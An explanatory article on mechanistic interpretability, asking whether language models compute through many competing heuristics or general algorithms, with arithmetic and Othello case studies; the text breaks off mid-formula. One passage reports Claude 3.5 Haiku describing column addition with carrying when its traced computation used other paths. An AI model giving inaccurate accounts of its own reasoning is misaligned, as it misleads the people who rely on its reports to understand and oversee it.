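# Modeling neural network cognition as competition among many partial heuristics

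## What does it mean to say that a network is many heuristics in competition?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers choose the procedure and the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the finished network follows. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, learn in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine a trained network's weights and internal activity to find out how it produces its outputs. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it may be widening.

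Some researchers describe a trained network as a large collection of heuristics. A heuristic here is a simple rule inside the network that responds to some inputs and pushes toward an answer that is often but not always right. The network adds up the contributions of many such rules, and no single procedure puts them in order, so researchers usually call this arrangement a "bag of heuristics". Two heuristics compete when they push toward different outputs on the same input.

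A language model asked "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" might convert 1.2 m to 120 cm and compare, or it might rely on two cruder cues. The number 110 is larger than 1.2, which favours 110 cm, and a metre is larger than a centimetre, which favours 1.2 m. Each cue gives the right answer for many comparisons. The cues agree on "5 m or 3 cm", which makes that question easy, but they conflict on "110 cm or 1.2 m", where the answer depends on which cue has more influence. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven language models with 4 to 32 billion weights on such questions. Accuracy was high when the two quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close, and the two cues predicted the models' preferences better than unit conversion did.

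### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, a vector called the residual stream. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, about a dozen in a small model and around a hundred in some large ones. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and neurons, which work on one token at a time. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and, if the result is high enough, writes a fixed pattern back. A "component" is any part that researchers can study separately, whether a head, a neuron or a whole layer.

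Heads and neurons add their output to the residual stream and do not overwrite what is already there. The final vector is therefore the sum of everything that the earlier components wrote, a fact on which *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) and many similar studies build. To choose the next token, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible output *a*:

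z(a) = u(a) · x = u(a) · c₁ + u(a) · c₂ + … + u(a) · cₙ

Here x is the final vector, c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the separate components (counting the token's initial encoding as one of them), and u(a) is a fixed vector that the model holds for output *a*. Most transformers also rescale x before this step, but on any one input the rescaling treats every term alike, so the sum survives. A standard formula, the softmax, then turns logits into probabilities:

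p(a) = exp z(a) / Σ exp z(b), with the sum running over all possible outputs b

The odds between two outputs, p(a)/p(b), therefore equal exp[z(a) − z(b)]. If a component adds 1 to the logit of "Austin" and leaves the other logits unchanged, it multiplies the odds of "Austin" against every alternative by about 2.7. If a second component adds 1 to the logit of "Dallas", the odds between "Austin" and "Dallas" return to their original value.

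Each term of the sum shows only what a component contributes directly. An early head may write something that a hundred later neurons use, but its own term leaves out those indirect effects. To measure them, researchers intervene on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an average or an unrelated value, and the change in the output shows how much depended on it. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one input into the run on another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies closely related methods to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the activity that represented Dallas, the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the activity for Texas with the activity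 for California, it answered "Sacramento".

A circuit is the subset of components and connections that accounts for a model's behaviour on a given task. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes circuits as small sets of interacting parts that together implement one function. To check a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the model's performance is left. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

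F = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

The quantity m measures performance, such as how far the right answer's logit exceeds the wrong one's. Researchers measure it with only the circuit intact, with everything ablated, and with the full model running. If the right answer leads by 3.6 with the circuit alone, by 0 with everything ablated, and by 4 in the full model, faithfulness is 0.9. This score depends on what researchers put in place of the ablated parts. It also doesn't show how the circuit works inside, since a faithful circuit may contain a single procedure or many heuristics.

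### Rival descriptions

A network might instead run a single general algorithm for each task. The best-known case is a one-layer transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained in 2023 on addition modulo 113, which is addition on a clock face with 113 hours. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) explains that the network first memorised its training examples and later developed a circuit that treats each number as an angle of rotation and combines two angles with the trigonometric formulas for adding them. A rotation past the full circle comes back round to the start, so the method gives the right remainder without a separate step. With this circuit, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on sums it had never seen.

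A lookup table lies at the other extreme. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, later nicknamed Blockhead, that converses by finding each input in an enormous stored list and returning the reply beside it. Language models recite some of their training text word for word, so this describes part of what they do. Unlike an entry in a table, however, a heuristic covers a whole class of inputs, so it can respond to inputs that were never stored. The difference is one of degree, because a bag of heuristics becomes a table if its rules narrow until each covers a single case.

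The remaining alternative is a unified planner, a system with one goal, a model of the world and a procedure that searches for actions that serve the goal. This alternative matters most for systems that act over many steps. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued against it, describing systems trained by trial and error as a grab bag of heuristics that happen to correlate with high reward. There is some evidence of planning inside language models. Lindsey and colleagues found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, activity for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" can appear before the second line begins, and that suppressing "rabbit" makes the model end the line with "habit" instead. They found such activity in about half the poems they examined. Planning one line of verse is much more limited than having one goal that governs the whole system.

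More than one of these descriptions can be true of the same answer. In the Dallas example, the researchers found that the model used both a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a direct connection from Dallas to Austin at the same time.

### How much the claim asserts

People who call a network a bag of competing heuristics may mean claims of quite different strength.

The weak claim is that the output is a sum of simple contributions. A transformer's output is a sum by construction, as the formula for the logits shows, so this part of the claim is poor evidence that the network consists of heuristics. Even the modular addition network fits, although it runs a general algorithm. When its rotation method uses only one circle, neighbouring answers score almost as well as the right one, so the network sums the results of five circles turning at different speeds to make the wrong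 answers cancel out. The weak claim is therefore informative only in saying that the contributions are simple. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) makes this more specific for factual recall, where several distinct mechanisms, none of them sufficient alone, add up to the right answer.

The middle claim is that the contributions are causally separable and often disagree. Heuristics are separable if one can be removed without much disturbing the others, and they disagree if they push toward different outputs on a fair share of inputs. The architecture guarantees neither. Lindsey and colleagues report that parallel mechanisms, some cooperating and some competing, are "the rule, not the exception" in the prompts they studied. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model reaches "basketball" through one pathway that starts from his name and another that starts from the word "sport" and favours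 sports in general. This is good evidence for several mechanisms, though in this example they agree. The evidence also comes from a selected group of prompts, and the method gave the researchers a satisfying account of about a quarter of those they tried. They used a simplified substitute for the model, then checked its predictions on the original.

The strong claim is that heuristics behave like competitors, gaining and losing influence according to how well they perform. This requires some record of past success. A trained network's weights no longer change, so a heuristic can gain influence only in the limited sense that some contexts activate it more than others do. It is more natural to look for lasting gains and losses during training. Shard theory, which explains an agent's decisions by learned influences that particular contexts activate, leans toward the strong claim. The claim is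 explicit in market models of reasoning, where limited procedures called traders place bets and grow richer or poorer.

The idea is older than deep learning. In Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium (1959), a design for recognising patterns, many "demons" each looked for one feature and gave a stronger signal the better it matched. Another demon chose the strongest signal, and the system could adjust the demons' weights and discard useless demons. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described human thought as the product of many small agents, none intelligent on its own, with other agents settling the conflicts between them.

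### The heuristics hypothesis

*The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a 2024 LessWrong post by a writer under the name Sodium, makes the boldest case for heuristics. It defines a heuristic as a local, interpretable and simple function that the network has learned from its training data. Each layer holds many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. One heuristic might add 5 to the "dog" direction when the network has detected both dog ears and a dog's snout, and another might be a stored link from the Eiffel Tower to Paris. The post claims that such functions, combined in new ways, are a useful model of everything a network computes. Any search or planning would also consist of heuristics. It also claims that a system only needs to learn many heuristics and how to combine them to reach and surpass artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the ability to do most intellectual work as well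 as people do. Sodium was fairly confident that models would grow more powerful mostly by learning and combining more heuristics, but less sure that this would lead as far as AGI. A later edit dropped the term AGI and predicted instead that all deep networks would be based on heuristics for the next ten years, however capable they became.

Sodium also describes what success would look like. In a "weak victory", researchers could break down the computation behind any single output into heuristics and rebuild the output from those alone. Sodium guesses that each output would involve a thousand to a million heuristics, but says in a footnote that the figure is made up. The breakdown need not predict what the model would do with a different input. A "medium victory" would cover every heuristic that a model uses for a recognisable task, and a "strong victory" would cover every heuristic in the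 model and how they all fit together. At each level, the explanation has to match the real computation, leave nothing out, include nothing unnecessary and make sense to people, probably with help from AI. Several different explanations of one output could meet these criteria, so researchers would not need to find a single true set of parts for the network.

The post's greatest weakness, which Sodium acknowledges, is that anything breaks down into heuristics if infinitely many are allowed. The hypothesis is then compatible with any behaviour of any future system. Sodium replies that the heuristics must also add up to something people can understand, and that this could turn out to be false.

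A commenter objected that the reply does not follow from the hypothesis. A logic gate is simple and easy to interpret, yet a computer built from millions of gates is nearly impossible to understand at that level. The claim that a network can be understood through its heuristics would therefore be a separate hypothesis. Another commenter suggested limits that would make the original hypothesis more specific. For instance, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others in the layers below, or pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Sodium preferred to wait for more experiments before adopting any such limit, and accepted that the hypothesis did not yet make many concrete predictions. The objection seems at least partly right, since calling a network a bag of heuristics rules out very little without a limit on the number of heuristics or the complexity of their connections.

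An exchange further down the page illustrates the difficulty. A reader brought up experiments by Tom McCoy and colleagues in which GPT-4 decoded shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Accuracy jumped at a shift of thirteen, by far the most common on the internet, which suggests memorised rules. Accuracy was also higher for small shifts than for larger ones, which the reader took as a sign of step-by-step reasoning. Sodium answered that a heuristic for moving a letter one place would produce the same pattern if the network could chain it only a limited number of times. The hypothesis could therefore easily explain this result too, but Sodium pointed out that the explanation also makes a prediction about the inside of the network. Some parts should turn *a* into *b* and *b* into *c*, and other parts should chain these steps.

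The post also cautions that simple heuristics are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers will tend to report more of them whatever the true proportions are.

### A motley mix

In Beckmann and Queloz's philosophical account, a language model contains many mechanisms, but not all of them are heuristics. They observe that little in a model's design or training limits how many mechanisms it develops, so it ends up with many different ones for each task. These run in parallel and vary enormously in quality, from recited text and shallow shortcuts to general circuits like the one for modular addition. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" and compare the output to the verdict of a "gigantic committee" whose members differ widely in expertise and mostly work alone.

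Their systematic evidence comes from a 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues, which measured how much a model's average error grows when its weights change slightly. The average is sensitive to weights that serve many kinds of input, but not to weights that matter only in rare cases, because those cases contribute little to it. Removing the insensitive parts suppressed word-for-word recitation and answering questions from memory, but largely spared logical reasoning and answering questions from a supplied text. This supports the view that broad kinds of mechanism can be separated, but doesn't show that individual heuristics can be.

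On this account, a network can also contain a good algorithm that other mechanisms outweigh. Researchers studying syllogisms found a circuit that handles logical form correctly, but its effect can be outweighed by mechanisms that respond to whether the statements are plausible. For example, a model is less likely to accept a valid argument about apples if one of its premises is that all vegetations are institutions. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a long run of right answers cannot show whether a model relies on a sound general mechanism or on many shortcuts. They grant that people use shortcuts too, but say people can also notice and override them, whereas the mechanisms in a language model "seem to lack centralized or hierarchical control". This claim is tentative, because the evidence is mainly that nobody has found more than scattered and isolated checks.

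### Four tests

A description of a network can fit everything and still be useless. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say a theory should make predictions that experiments can check, and should give up detail for insight, because a theory as detailed as the thing it describes helps nobody. Their subject is how networks learn, but the standard suits heuristics equally well. We can apply it by asking four questions, and the experiment on centimetres and metres illustrates an answer to each.

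Sasaki and colleagues tested whether the parts have separate causal effects. They searched the models' internal activity for one region that carried the comparison of numbers and another that carried the comparison of units. They then replaced each with activity from a different question and checked whether the answer changed as expected. It did so more reliably than when they replaced regions chosen to represent the two lengths on a common scale. Testing alternatives is essential in this kind of work because, as *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) notes, a method with too much freedom can find structure that is not there. Sasaki and colleagues used the same total amount of internal activity for every candidate, and the alternatives also beat chance. The experiment supports two separate comparisons, but it cannot show that either is crude, because the expected answer came from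 adding the exact difference in numbers to the exact difference in units, both on a logarithmic scale. For real lengths, that sum always gives the correct result.

The evidence for crude cues comes from testing whether the parts predict the model's errors. Sasaki and colleagues fitted simple formulas to the strength of a model's preference for one answer over the other, then measured how much of the variation each formula explained on new questions. In one model, the true difference in length explained 2% of the variation on close comparisons, where mistakes are concentrated. Which number is larger and which unit is larger together explained 76%, while the exact sizes of those two differences explained only 6%. The model's preferences depended mainly on the direction of each cue and little on its size.

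Over the full range of new questions, the two crude cues explained 82% of the variation in behaviour, and the true difference explained 69%. This is a mild test of whether the cues predict behaviour on new inputs, because the new questions came from the same ranges of numbers and units as the old ones. A harder test would fit the formula on some units and apply it to others, or use problems with several steps. Sasaki and colleagues studied only short, direct answers, and they do not claim to have found the circuit or ruled out every other explanation.

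*Is the account shorter or more accurate than a single algorithm?* Adding heuristics can always make a bag more accurate, so length has to count against it. When Sasaki and colleagues gave their formula every cue on their list, it explained 89% of the variation overall, up from 82%, but its score on close comparisons fell from 76% to 69%. The two-cue account is nearly as brief as unit conversion and describes what the model does much more accurately. For the modular addition network, the single algorithm is the better account, because one rule about rotations covers all 12,769 possible sums and a list of partial rules that did the same would be far longer.

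## Do language models do arithmetic with many heuristics or one algorithm?

Arithmetic is a sharper test than comparing centimetres with metres, because exact general methods exist and anyone can check the answer. Column addition, for example, works for numbers of any length. A language model might learn this or another general method, memorise problems from its training text, or combine many partial rules. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in detail for partial rules in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. Other researchers have found that models represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which looks much more like a single algorithm. The choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, since both sides examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, two models with 6 to 7 billion weights.

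### The rules behind 226 − 68

Nikankin and colleagues also tested Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. They used bare problems such as "226 - 68 =", with numbers from 0 to 300 and results that fit in a single token. Llama3-8B, their main subject, correctly answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications.

They first used activation patching to find which parts of the model are important. They ran the model on "226 - 68 =" and replaced the output of one attention head, or of one layer's neurons, with the same part's output on an unrelated problem such as "21 + 17 =". A part is important if the swap makes 158 less likely or 38 more likely. In the first layer, neurons add information about each number, for instance that it is greater than 100 or ends in 8. A few attention heads then copy the two numbers and the operation to the position of the equals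 sign, where neurons in the middle and late layers produce the answer. Simple classifiers could read the answer from the model's internal activity only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

The resulting circuit contains all the neurons but only six attention heads for addition, subtraction and division, and twenty for multiplication. Its faithfulness averaged 0.96. Nikankin and colleagues measured performance as the right answer's logit divided by the highest logit of any token. A right answer whose logit was slightly below the highest would therefore still score nearly 1, so the average does not mean that the circuit solved 96% of the problems.

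They then narrowed the circuit down to single neurons. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each middle and late layer were enough for high faithfulness. Many of these neurons respond to recognisable patterns. For example, neuron 12,439 in layer 24 fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. After looking through many such neurons, the researchers defined five kinds of rule.

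| Kind of rule | Example | Does 226 − 68 = 158 fit the example? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The result lies between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Remainder | The first number is even | Yes |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 6 in the tens place | No |
| Equal numbers | The two numbers are the same | No |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 | No |

A rule about only one of the numbers, such as "the first number is even", cannot determine the result. Neurons with such rules often write information for later neurons to use. Neurons whose rules depend on both numbers tend to raise the logits of particular results directly.

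A made-up example shows how crude rules can give an exact answer. Suppose the correct answer is 158. One neuron adds 1 to the logit of every number from 150 to 180, another does the same for numbers that end in 8, and a third for numbers with a 5 in the tens place. Each neuron also raises the logits of many wrong answers, but these gain at most 2 in total (as 168, 151 and 258 do), while 158 gains 3.

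A program sorted the neurons by comparing the problems that a rule covers with an equal number of problems on which the neuron was most active. If the two sets shared at least 60% of their problems, the neuron counted as following the rule. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The figure depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by estimating the errors by hand, and on the long list of candidate rules, which included ranges, remainders and digit patterns.

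Ablation provides better evidence because it tests whether the labels predict what a neuron does. For each rule, Nikankin and colleagues switched off its neurons and retested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it does not. Average accuracy fell from 95% to about 66% on the covered problems and fell less on the others. Some neurons miss cases their rule should cover, which partly explains why accuracy did not collapse. Each problem also fits several rules, so the remaining neurons still push toward the right answer.

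In a second experiment, the researchers removed several rules at once by switching off neurons whose rules fitted each problem. Accuracy fell much further than when they switched off the same number of neurons whose rules did not fit, and the result also held for Llama3-70B. The labels therefore identify neurons that matter for a particular problem.

In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers from Llama3-8B, the problems that the model got wrong unexpectedly had more neurons whose rules fit them, on average. But those neurons' total push toward the right answer was slightly weaker. This is limited evidence about competition, because the measurement covers only the push toward the right answer and does not show which neurons supported the wrong number that the model chose.

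Nikankin and colleagues also looked at how the rules develop, using saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000 of training to step 143,000. Neurons settled into their final rules gradually. At each earlier stage, the neurons that already had their final rules supplied on average 79% of what all the heuristic neurons contributed. Switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules fit the problem brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. They found no sign of a different method that the heuristics later replaced, whereas the modular addition network memorised its examples before it developed a general circuit. But an earlier method could have come and gone before step 23,000, the first copy they examined, which they chose because the model could already do some arithmetic. Pythia-6.9B was also poor at arithmetic, getting only 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right even at the end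 of training.

### Adding by rotation

The rival account starts from how models represent numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Tianyi Zhou and colleagues found that models add using Fourier features, which are quantities inside the model that rise and fall like waves as the number being represented increases. The models used slow waves to estimate the size of a sum and fast waves to find its remainders, such as whether it is odd or even.

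Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, turned this into a more complete account of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. They used every addition problem with two numbers from 0 to 99. In their account, a model represents a number *a* by nine quantities:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with one cosine and one sine for each period T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

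A fixed matrix C converts these nine quantities into the model's internal activity, so that h(a) = C · B(a). Each cosine and sine pair gives the number's position on a circle, and the position repeats every T steps. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 share a position, so the position gives the last digit. The position on the circle with period 2 gives whether the number is odd or even. Adding the linear term *a* to a single circle stretches it into a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole structure a generalised helix.

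To add two numbers, it is enough to add their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total, less full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The sum is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The sum is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The sum ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The sum is 95, or differs from it by a multiple of 100 |

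The model stores the cosine and sine of each angle instead of the angle, so to add two angles it needs to compute the cosine and sine of their sum from these values. The standard formula for the cosine is cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β, and there is a similar one for the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that models use these formulas, but they could not isolate that step.

They did find good evidence for the stages before and after it. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and neurons in layers 19 to 27 convert it into logits. To test the representation, the researchers gave the model a different first number, then replaced the resulting activity with the nine-part formula's values for the original number. This raised the right answer's logit by 7.2, compared with 8.3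 when they used the model's actual activity for the original number. A general statistical summary of the same size raised it by 6.1, and a polynomial by 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no useful effect, which suggests that the formula did not work merely because it was flexible enough to fit anything.

The circles also help explain why a model would not simply use a number line. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line almost perfectly to GPT-J's representations of numbers. Yet when they added numbers along that line, fewer than 20% of answers up to 100 were right, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right. Small errors on a long line are enough to confuse 94 with 95, but a circle that records whether a number is odd or even puts those two numbers on opposite sides.

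### Two paths to 95

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku when they traced how it answers 36 + 59. The model uses two parallel paths. One adds approximate values, combining something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. It contains a feature, meaning a pattern of activity with a recognisable role, that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature works like an entry in a memorised addition table and leads to a sum ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

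This method gives the right answer whenever the rough estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum. It needs no separate carrying step because the rough path already determines which group of ten the answer is in.

The researchers then asked the model how it had reached 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. When the researchers traced the first answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same two paths as before. The reply was right that 6 and 9 matter, but the traced paths did not include the column method it described. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do arithmetic through a separate process. A fluent account of a method is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. This is a single example, and the model gave its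 explanation after answering rather than writing out its working beforehand.

The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active outside ordinary sums. One case was a list of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add about 39 minutes to a start time that ended in 6. Another was a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of publication, 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. A partial rule for a narrow computation can therefore apply in many kinds of text.

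In the expression (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 push directly toward the output "9" and also supply the 9 that the multiplication needs. The intermediate result therefore competes with the final answer, and the outcome depends on context. Here, other features that respond to the form of the expression favour carrying out the multiplication, and the model answers 27.

### One algorithm in pieces

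The three accounts have much in common. Nikankin and colleagues found range rules and remainder rules, Kantamneni and Tegmark found slow and fast circles, and Lindsey and colleagues found a path for rough size and a path for the last digit. A simplified version of the rotation method shows how they could all describe the same thing. Suppose that the true sum is *s*, and that the model gives each possible answer *c* the score

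S(c) = cos(2π(c − s)/2) + cos(2π(c − s)/5) + cos(2π(c − s)/10) + cos(2π(c − s)/100)

For 36 + 59, the answer 95 scores 4 because every cosine equals 1, while 94 scores only 1.1. On its own, the first term looks like a remainder rule because it is 1 for every odd number and −1 for every even one, and the last term looks like a range rule because it is highest for numbers near 95. A researcher who examined one term at a time would find four crude heuristics, although together the terms make up one general method.

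The same formula predicts that wrong answers will often be off by 10. The answer 85 scores 3.8, nearly as much as 95, because the first three terms are the same for numbers that differ by 10. Kantamneni and Tegmark found this pattern in GPT-J, where 46% of wrong numerical answers were too low by 10 and 28% were too high by 10. Answers that were too low by 10 were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, which suggests that the model wasn't failing to carry. The errors seem to arise when the model converts the helix into an answer.

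*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether such neurons work together. It identifies 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B, about 0.2% of the layer's total, that account for most of the layer's contribution to addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons divide into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Within a group, each neuron outputs a vector of varying length, and these vectors add up to one that points to the sum's correct position on a circle.

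One neuron in the period-2 group fires when an even number and an odd number give an odd sum, and another fires when two even numbers give an even sum. Nikankin and colleagues would probably classify both as remainder heuristics. Switching off just these two neurons made the model less certain between the right answer and the numbers next to it, which is what we would expect if the pair refines an estimate that other neurons supply.

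The model also uses the same neurons for questions about the calendar. For "What month is six months after August?", Llama-3.1-8B treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around a circle of twelve months. When Feucht and colleagues copied the internal sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. Copying in the other direction made the model answer an addition problem with 14, and sometimes 114. The answer 114 fits the rotation account because 14 and 114 occupy the same position on every circle whose period divides 100.

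This shared mechanism is stronger evidence for an algorithm than waves alone, because it works on different kinds of question and its parts have related functions. But to change the model's answers by moving the sum around the circles, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to about ten times their normal size. Goodfire, the company where much of the research took place, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason in its summary, *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. Feucht and colleagues also studied only one model in depth and did not work out how it turns 14 into February.

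The ablation experiments of Nikankin and colleagues cannot show whether a model uses many heuristics or one algorithm. If a neuron fires only for even sums, removing it will hurt accuracy more on even sums than on odd ones, whether the neuron is an independent rule or part of a rotation. Removing every neuron that fits a problem will ruin the answer in either case. A better test would check whether the neurons depend on each other in the exact way that rotation requires. The 28 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B largely pass that test for small sums.

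Rotation does not fully explain how the models do arithmetic, though. Nikankin and colleagues argue that Fourier features are only part of the mechanism, and some of the rules they found, such as the one for equal numbers, do not resemble a simple wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix did less well than a general statistical summary for whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. They also found that the helix fit the sum less well in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and they acknowledge that rotation may be one of several methods.

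Different models may also learn different methods. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports experiments on models trained from scratch to add. When each answer was a single token, several strategies worked, and the training procedure influenced which kind of representation appeared. When answers took several tokens, each token required a sum modulo 1,000, and the models developed circular representations of numbers. For small additions, the best current description is probably one general method that many partly reliable neurons carry out together. For multiplication and division, the evidence for a common algorithm is much weaker, and a bag of heuristics remains the better description.

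### Words, code and longer numbers

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether a model's heuristics depend on how a problem is written by giving three Llama models the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. Performance varied a good deal across formats, with Llama-3-8B getting 97% of multiplications right in code, 75% in symbols and 65% in words. Yet many of the most important neurons were the same in all three formats. Keeping only these shared neurons in the later layers preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction, and removing them did severe damage.

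The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying activity from the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none. The result shows that the shared neurons can carry the right answer in every format. It is weaker evidence of where the original failure began, because activity from late in a successful run may already contain the answer, and copying it would then correct the output even if the mistake happened earlier.

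A neuron also may not keep the same role across formats. Nearly all the shared neurons for addition, subtraction and multiplication fitted some kind of rule in every format, but on average only 31% fitted exactly the same kinds in all three formats (54% for addition). Partial agreement was much higher, at 75% between any two formats, because a neuron can fit several kinds at once. The neurons are more stable than the labels researchers give them, which is a reason not to treat the labels as the model's own units.

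This problem comes from the definition of a heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues define heuristics by the patterns in a neuron's activity. Sasaki and colleagues, who study quantities with units, call a cue a heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone would sometimes give the wrong answer. By that definition, each short-period circle in the rotation method is also a heuristic, since knowing only that a sum is odd is not enough to identify it. The important difference is that the circles can combine to give the exact sum, whereas the number and unit cues combine too crudely to settle close comparisons.

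A model that writes the sum of multi-digit numbers from left to right has to choose the first digit before it has written the digits that determine the carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025), Tanja Baeumel, Josef van Genabith and Simon Ostermann argue that models look only one digit ahead to predict the carry. In 147 + 255, the hundreds digits add up to 3 and the tens digits add up to 9, so whether the answer begins with 3 or 4 depends on the units, which are two digits ahead. With two numbers, this uncertainty arises only when the next column adds up to 9. With four numbers, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to 3, so any column total ending in 7, 8 or 9 leaves the digit to its left uncertain. The shortcut therefore works for most sums of two numbers but fails much more often when there are more numbers to add.

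Other studies of arithmetic on longer numbers also find that models treat digits separately. *Close enough?* (2026) describes work by Baeumel and colleagues in which models used different circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when a three-digit number was a single token. It also describes a model of errors in ten-digit addition, in which answers tend to be off by one because noise pushes a carry over the boundary between digits. Chunyuan Deng and colleagues offer a related explanation, that models learn symbolic patterns linking groups of digits in the question to digits in the answer. These accounts are closer to column addition than rotation on a few circles is, but they suggest that models do it imperfectly.

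Most of the detailed evidence comes from numbers that fit in one token. Nikankin and colleagues point out that human methods depend on separating a number into digits, so a model that reads one digit at a time might work quite differently. They also acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, and that a neuron outside those categories may follow a pattern nobody has recognised. About 9% of their important neurons fitted no rule.

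All of these detailed circuit studies also required the model to answer at once, without written working. A model that writes out a column addition can refer back to each digit and carry, so it replaces one hard step with several easy ones. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better mathematics may require fundamental changes to model design and training, but their evidence supports that conclusion only for answers produced in a single step. Individual steps of a written solution may still rely on heuristics, but the written procedure can set the order in which the model applies them and let it catch their mistakes.

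## Can a collection of heuristics add up to a world model or a plan?

Some networks appear to represent the situation behind their inputs, such as the position of every piece on a game board. Researchers often call this internal representation a "world model". Some networks also appear to plan, working out moves in advance. Experiments on board games and street routes show that world models and plans are hard to separate from a bag of heuristics in practice, even though they sound like its opposite.

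### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs along a row, column or diagonal between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in a game from the earlier ones. It learned from 20 million games of random legal moves and was given no board, colours or rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. To rule out memorisation, the researchers trained another copy, leaving out all games that began with one particular move of the four possible openings. That copy's predictions were still illegal just 0.02%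 of the time.

They then looked for the board inside the model with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a chosen fact from a network's internal activity. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did badly at classifying each square as black, white or empty. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, instead labeled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). With these labels, linear probes were up to 99.6% accurate. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) found a similar accuracy of 99.4% on 1,000 new games.

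A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model uses it. Nanda and colleagues therefore edited the board. To turn one of the opponent's discs into "mine", they added a vector to the residual stream:

x′ = x + αv

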